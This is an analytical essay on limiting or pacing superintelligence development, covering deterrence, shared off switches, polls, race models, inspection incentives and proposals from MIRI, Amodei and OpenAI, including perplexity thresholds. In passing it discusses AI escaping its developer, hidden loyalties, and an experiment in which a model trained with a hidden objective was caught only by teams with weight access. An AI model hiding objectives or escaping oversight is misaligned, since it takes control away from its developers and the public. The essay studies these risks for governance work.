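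Another difficulty is where to draw red lines. Hendrycks and Khoja want to deter fully autonomous AI research, which could lead to rapid recursive self-improvement. Critics say this might produce a superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections are of months or years, and that deterrence can work without precise lines, as it does against cyberattacks on the American power grid. But AI companies are automating their research step by step, and a state could approach full autonomy without taking any single step that clearly justified an attack.

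MAIM also conflicts with strong confinement. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) observes that security would have to be strong enough to keep AI from terrorists and criminals, yet weak enough for rival states to see one another's progress and disrupt it. If a military programme were well hidden, rivals might attack because they wrongly believed it was close to success, or fail to notice when it was.

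*Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that deterrence works only if the main governments already share the beliefs behind it, and that better hardware and algorithms will probably make it temporary. The paper also accepts that a race without deterrence carries its own risk of escalation. This is Hendrycks and Khoja's main defence of deterrence, since they argue that states would have a motive for sabotage whether or not anyone had named it. They are probably right about the motive, which makes inspection and regular talks between rivals valuable, but it doesn't show that threats of sabotage would keep the peace.

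### Between full openness and full secrecy

Bostrom's 2025 paper proposes "open global investment", in which private companies develop AGI and people and governments everywhere can buy shares in them. The host government regulates the companies but promises not to seize them. Foreign shareholders would profit if an American company succeeded, so their governments would have less reason to race or attack. Anthropic's stock-market listing in November was a step towards this model.

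To make the promise credible, Bostrom suggests placing data centres in several countries and giving foreign governments a shared off switch. For example, nine countries could each hold a digital key, and the data centres would run only while at least four of them regularly sent approval. Stopping the system would therefore take at least six countries acting together.

Open investment lowers the risk of conflict between states and of exclusive national ownership. It does not by itself make the AI safer, and it distributes power by wealth. Bostrom calculates that influence over an American state project would be spread less equally across the world than share ownership is. He puts the Gini coefficient (0 for perfect equality, 1 for one person holding everything) at 0.96 for the state project and roughly 0.90–0.92 for share ownership. But a poor American has a vote and may own no shares. In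 Bostrom's illustration, a founder's share carries 1,000 votes and an ordinary share carries one. The host government could still deny the product to foreign shareholders, as the June letter denied Fable to foreign customers.

A second arrangement is to publish safety research and keep capabilities research private. *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment*, a post on LessWrong, argues that alignment methods help a state avoid losing control but don't help it defeat rivals, so a state gives up almost no advantage by publishing them. Suppose two states each have a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence, and a new method halves that chance. The chance that at least one loses control is 19% without the method, 14.5% if only one state uses it and 9.75% if both do.

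The post concedes that some methods, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, improve both alignment and capability, and proposes removing the sensitive details from these. Its claim that the other methods have no military value is hasty, since an army would gain a great deal from AI that reliably followed orders. Publication therefore lowers the risk of losing control but leaves the risk of misuse, and could help a dictator obtain obedient AI.

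Restricting access to vetted users lowers the risk of criminal misuse but not the risk of an AI escaping from its developer. It can also concentrate power if the approved users are all large companies and security agencies. Davidson and colleagues want several independent institutions to have access to powerful AI. If a legislature, the courts and outside researchers could use the same systems as the executive, vetting would keep out criminals without giving one branch of government a monopoly. Someone would still have to choose the users, and in June officials chose them without published criteria.

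Outside evaluators working in a company's laboratory could look for dangerous behaviour and hidden loyalties without revealing the company's methods to rivals. Their level of access matters. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only use the model as a customer would, failed. Real evaluators would have a harder job, because they would not know whether there was anything to find.

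Evaluators would reduce the risk that a company deceives itself or the public about its AI. They would not stop a race, and they could not stop a dangerous training run unless the law gave them or a regulator that power. They would also need access to military programmes, where hidden loyalties could do the most harm and governments have the strongest reasons to keep outsiders away.

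## Would people agree to limit or forbid superintelligence?

A law that let a regulator stop a dangerous training run would need support from voters and the politicians they elect. American polls suggest that voters want tighter control of AI, but it is less clear that they want a ban. Even if they do, they might not get one, because each company and country has a reason to continue while the others stop.

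### What polls find

In September 2026 AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago, surveyed American adults. Eight in ten thought the government should make it a priority to keep AI under human control, Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) adds that people had little confidence in either party to manage AI.

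ABC News, The Washington Post and the polling company Ipsos published a larger poll in October. It covered more than 2,500 people, according to a Czech report, iDNES.cz's *Dvě třetiny Američanů odmítají nová datová centra*. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that 57% called AI bad for society, but 50% called it good for them personally. One-third saw a high risk of human extinction from AI, with 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans holding this view. Far more saw a high risk of hacking (73%) or heavy job losses (65%).

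Public support for stopping AI depends on what would be stopped. A September poll described in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. But in a study covered by Mousicos (2026) in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. The same person could give both answers, since someone may like chatbots but want nobody to build a superintelligence. Others may object to companies building one but accept a public project.

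Public support also depends on the conditions attached to a limit. In an October 2025 poll of 2,000 American adults by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, a combined 64% said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. In a January 2025 YouGov poll of 2,344 British adults for the campaign group ControlAI, 60% favoured outlawing AI smarter than people, while 87% favoured a law requiring developers to prove their systems safe before release.

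Campaign groups commissioned both polls, and most respondents had probably not thought about superintelligence for long. Support for a ban might fall once opponents argued that it would mean losing cures or letting China get ahead. The polls also did not measure Chinese opinion, though a treaty would need China's agreement. They do show that a politician who proposed strict rules would not be going against American or British voters.

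### The statement and the letter

The Future of Life Institute also organised the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is both strong public buy-in and broad scientific consensus that development would be safe and controllable. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed it. So did political opponents, including Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and Susan Rice, who served in the Obama and Biden administrations.

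The signatories did not define consensus or say who would decide whether it existed. If nine in ten scientists had to agree, a small group of committed sceptics could keep the ban in force for decades, but if a bare majority were enough, the ban could end while thousands of experts still expected disaster. Leaving such questions open helped keep the statement short enough for both Bannon and Rice to sign.

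AI company employees made a different appeal in July 2026, in a letter whose title, "Pacing the Frontier", refers to the pace of development, not to prohibition. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, counts 1,134 signatories from companies including OpenAI. The signatories know the technology well and could lose money if it slows down, so their concern is harder to dismiss as ignorance or self-interest. But they also have a professional stake in the work continuing in some form.

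### Why a race can continue when everyone wants it to slow

In their 2013 paper "Racing to the Precipice", Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has an ability *c*, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Safety takes time, so a team's speed is *c* − *s*. The fastest team wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

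A team gets 1 if it wins without a disaster, and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. At *e* = 0, a team doesn't care who wins. At *e* = 1, it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know one another's abilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can overtake it by choosing slightly less than *s* − Δ. Overtaking is worth about *s* − Δ to the runner-up, and letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The runner-up will therefore overtake if *s* is greater than Δ/*e*, so the leader can afford a safety level of only

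*s* = Δ/*e*

or 1 if Δ/*e* is larger than 1. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, which leaves a 40% chance of disaster. If the lead shrinks to 0.1, the chance rises to 80%.

If no team knows anyone's ability, including its own, each of the *n* teams chooses *s* = μ/(*ne*), again capped at 1. The table gives the chance of disaster when abilities range from 0 to 4, a range wide enough that skill usually matters more than cutting corners.

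| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's ability | Everyone knows every team's ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 20% | 45% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0% | 27% |

A disaster is more likely when there are more teams and more enmity between them. Surprisingly, it can also be more likely when teams know where they stand in the race. Two teams that discover they are almost level will both cut safety to get ahead, whereas teams that don't know where they stand have less reason to expect that a small cut would decide the race.

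The model is heavily simplified. Its teams cannot talk, drop out or lose customers because of an accident. Second place is worth nothing to a team unless it feels goodwill towards the winner, whereas real AI companies earn money without being first. But the model explains how every team could prefer a slower race and still refuse to slow down alone. It also suggests that companies could increase the danger by publishing how capable their AI systems are without agreeing on any limit.

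### What inspections and penalties would change

In this example, two companies must each decide whether to wait for better safety methods or keep racing. The invented numbers below show what each outcome is worth to the company making the choice.

| | Rival waits | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company waits | 60 | 20 |
| Company races | 70 | 40 |

The two companies do better if both wait (60 each) than if both race (40 each). But each does better by racing, whatever its rival does, so both race. A promise to wait doesn't help if neither can check whether the other is keeping it.

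Inspections and fines can change the choice. If a company expects its rival to wait, it will wait too as long as the expected fine for cheating is more than 10. If it expects its rival to cheat, the expected fine has to exceed 20. If inspectors caught half of all cheats, the actual fine would have to exceed 20 in the first case and 40 in the second. If they caught one in ten, it would have to exceed 100 or 200. Better inspection therefore allows smaller fines and gives companies more reason to trust each other.

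Some limits are much easier to check than others. A large training run occupies thousands of chips for weeks and uses a lot of power, so inspectors could compare a company's records with its chips and electricity bills. A rule against using a new model for research is harder to check, because one engineer can ask the model for an idea in a minute. Inspectors would need the company's internal usage logs and enough access to notice when work labeled as safety research was really capabilities research.

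Companies that agree among themselves to slow down also face a legal problem. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict output, and a joint delay could look like a cartel. The risk is serious enough that Seul, Kully and Serafino (2026) wrote *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts*. Amodei said in September that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*). A law requiring the delay would remove most of this problem and bind companies that refused to join.

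### Three kinds of limit

The current proposals differ in what would trigger a limit and in who could enforce it.

| Proposal | Trigger | Enforcer | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft treaty (2025) | Training that uses more than 10²⁴ operations | A coalition of states led by the United States and China | Pressure on violators, with sabotage or force as a last resort |
| Amodei's principles (2026) | Unacceptable risk, or a large gain in capability | Government agencies | Power to block training, internal use or release |
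| OpenAI's evolving limits (2026) | Capability thresholds, with no number | None named | None named |

MIRI's proposed treaty is the strictest. It would ban the largest training runs, monitor smaller ones and require owners to register even modest clusters of advanced chips. It would also restrict research that makes training more efficient, to keep the limit on training runs from going out of date. That limit is well below the current frontier. Training GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 21 times as much computing power as the limit allows, and training DeepSeek-V3.2, which anyone can download, took about four times as much. The treaty would therefore stop companies from training new models like those already in everyday use.

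That gives a wide margin of safety if superintelligence is close, but it also makes it much harder to persuade governments to sign the treaty. They would have to restrict an existing industry to prevent a danger that many of their advisers doubt. The treaty's threats of sabotage and force would also carry the same risk of a mistaken attack as MAIM.

Amodei's principles would leave the industry in place. They are risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that companies would assess a frontier model's risks when they began training it, when they began using it internally, and before they released it. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, national security and loss of control.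 The rules would apply only to frontier companies.

The speed limit, the most original part, would make a company wait 60 to 90 days after training a much more capable model before using it to improve the next one. A qualified agency could extend the wait, and safety research would be exempt. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait is a trial of the same idea.

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, thinks a 14-day wait is absurdly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he compares the industry to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 km/h when he ought to stop. He supposes that six more generations of Claude might follow once recursive self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months, much closer to the "extra year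 or two" that Amodei said in September could greatly reduce the risk.

Even the longer wait could achieve less than this, because a company could make three large improvements instead of six smaller ones and halve its total waiting time. It could also make many improvements, each too small to trigger the rule. To prevent both, the agency would have to measure progress since the last wait, not just the difference between one model and the next, and it would need the power to lengthen the wait after an unusually large jump.

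Amodei would have an agency set the capability thresholds and gives no numbers himself. He prefers thresholds to limits on computing power because he thinks regulation should depend on whether safety has kept up with ability. Federal law would set a minimum that states could exceed, and companies that complied could still be liable for harm caused by carelessness, as Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) explains.

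Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports most of this proposal but doubts that it would constrain a company determined to evade it. He asks who would audit the risk reports and decide whether they were good enough. He also says that evaluators already working inside the companies have less access than employees, partly because the companies want to protect trade secrets. These are good objections to the proposal as it stands, but an agency that can block training has more leverage than one that can only read reports.

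He also asks Amodei whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined it. A working global agreement would remove Amodei's worry about authoritarian states getting ahead, but not his other reasons for rejecting a pause, which are that AI has great benefits and that companies can build it safely. His answer would show whether he disagrees with treaty supporters about what is achievable or what is desirable.

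OpenAI's proposal is the least specific. It calls for limits on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people, and for developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before they pass each limit. To pass the first, they would have to show they could still monitor their models. But as Constantin points out, OpenAI doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. When OpenAI first wrote about governing superintelligence, in 2023, it did at least suggest an inspector modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. According to the payoff table above, both companies would keep racing if a limit had no inspector and no penalty.

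### Can perplexity set the limit?

OpenAI wants to base its thresholds partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the words that actually come next in a text the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ, then

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

A model that gives each next word a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. A model that gives one word a probability of 1/2 and the next a probability of 1/32 also has a perplexity of 8. A perfect predictor would score 1. In practice, the calculation uses tokens instead of words.

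Pachocki published OpenAI's scores on 22 November in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He gives the logarithm of perplexity, measured on OpenAI's own code. The middle column below converts his figures, assuming he uses natural logarithms.

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.7 | GPT-3.5, which could hold a fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 2.5 | GPT-4, which could make good use of written reasoning |
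| 0.76 | 2.1 | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | Further "transformative capabilities" that he can't yet name |

OpenAI's chief scientist proposes that developers agree not to pass a certain level until they reach a concrete milestone in monitoring AI, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. He thinks this is urgent because AI could produce a rush of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. According to a Reuters report cited in IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), he does not specify the milestone or who would verify it.

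Unlike a limit on computing power, a limit on perplexity accounts for gains from better algorithms. Regulators can also measure perplexity before they know which new abilities a model has.

But perplexity doesn't capture abilities that models gain after pretraining. Pachocki acknowledges that chain-of-thought reasoning makes models far more capable without lowering their perplexity. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, though OpenAI released them almost three years apart and GPT-5.2 could do much more. A company could stop at the agreed perplexity and keep making its AI more powerful in other ways.

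Scores from different companies are also hard to compare. Suppose two models predict the same 1,000 characters of text equally well, each with a total uncertainty of 500 bits. If one company's software divides the text into 250 tokens, its model has 2 bits of uncertainty per token and a perplexity of 4. If the other company's software divides it into 125 tokens, its model has 4 bits per token and a perplexity of 16. Measuring bits per character would give both models a score of 0.5. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, has suggested a similar correction. Microsoft could report a comparable score of 0.819 for its own model only because it used OpenAI's test text and the same method of dividing it.

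A company could also try to avoid a limit by training on less text of the kind used in the test, which would make its model look weaker than it was. An independent body could make this harder by keeping a varied set of test texts secret and changing them regularly.

None of these corrections would show how intelligent an AI is relative to people, which is what OpenAI's limits are supposed to control. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues tested people on next-token prediction in 2022 and found them consistently worse at it than even small language models. By that measure, AI surpassed people years ago, when it still failed at most of their work. No perplexity score corresponds to human intelligence, and nobody knows the lowest achievable score, because part of any text is unpredictable.

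Researchers could learn what a score means in human terms by testing what models at that level can do. But the mathematical results at 0.76 surprised OpenAI's own staff, so the tests could come too late. Regulators could use perplexity as a warning sign that they should examine a model before its developer goes further. To limit how far AI exceeds people, they would also need to compare models directly with people on research, persuasion, planning and other tasks that affect who is in control.

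### Where governments stand

The White House opposes a slowdown. Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax", and after the October poll a White House spokeswoman said he was determined to keep America leading the world in superintelligence while protecting its consumers. His September accord with AI companies is voluntary. In that poll, 67% of Americans disapproved of his handling of AI, and majorities in both parties thought the federal government was doing too little to regulate it.

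Democrats will take control of Congress in January 2027, according to *Страх от загуба на контрол*, a Bulgarian news report. That makes hearings and bills more likely, but a binding law would still have to get past a filibuster and a possible veto. Voters' worries may lead to narrower laws instead. Data centres became an issue in close races in Ohio and Michigan before the November elections, and a legislator can please voters by blocking a local data centre without taking a position on superintelligence.

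American states can act sooner. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but it does not limit how capable a model may be. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is small for a company that spends billions of dollars on chips.

The European Union has stronger powers over sales. Under its AI Act, developers of the most powerful general models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The European Commission can fine them up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order them to withdraw a model from the European market. That could influence American companies, which want European customers. But these powers would have much less effect on a company that used a superintelligence only inside its American laboratories.

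China has not accepted the case for a slowdown led by American companies. Alberto reports that the *Global Times*, a state-run newspaper, called Amodei's September plan an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance. That criticism is easy to understand, because Amodei also supports chip export controls, so he is asking China to cooperate on safety while trying to keep it behind. Even so, the American and Chinese governments have agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents. The hotline could prevent a misunderstanding after an accident, but it does not let either country inspect the other's data centres or require either to stop training.

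No major government has accepted a ceiling on AI capability. Existing rules mostly require companies to test, report or withdraw particular models, and governments can impose these requirements without agreeing on how intelligent AI should become.

### Objections to limits

Some critics fear that limits would give too much power to regulators and the companies they regulate. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, criticizes Amodei for writing at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could switch it off. Like David Sacks, Le Pogam also warns of regulatory capture, in which large companies use the rules to keep out competitors.

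Amodei's exemption for smaller companies partly addresses this. A start-up with an ordinary product would have no new duties, but one about to reach the frontier would suddenly face tests its rivals already knew how to pass. Published criteria, a right of appeal and independent funding for the agency would reduce the danger of favouritism. But officials with the power to block an AI for safety reasons can also use that power politically, as the improvised customer approvals in June showed.

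A second worry is that limits would help rivals who ignored them. Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If a new model speeds up research by 25%, a 90-day wait sets a company back by about 22 days' work. With two such models a year, the company loses about 45 days, or a quarter of a six-month lead. If each new model doubles the speed of research, the company loses 180 days, and the whole lead is gone within a year.

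But that is also when the wait is most needed. A country could keep to the rule for a while if chip controls slowed its rivals, but it would face growing pressure to abandon it. Limits in one country can allow time for an agreement with others, but they are unlikely to replace one.

Delay would also postpone whatever good a superintelligence could do. About 60 million people die each year. If a superintelligence could prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would result in six million more deaths. With eight billion people alive, a year's delay would save as many lives on average if it reduced the chance of human extinction by 0.075 percentage points. The tenth is a guess, as is any estimate of how much delay would reduce the risk. The calculation also ignores future generations, and including them would favour caution.

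The comparison depends mainly on what people would do with the extra year. If alignment researchers could use it to solve problems in existing models, as Amodei expects, even a small chance of success could justify the delay. If they could learn little without more powerful AI to study, much of the year would be wasted. A limit on superintelligence alone would also do less harm than a broader one, because companies could still use less capable AI to look for new medicines.
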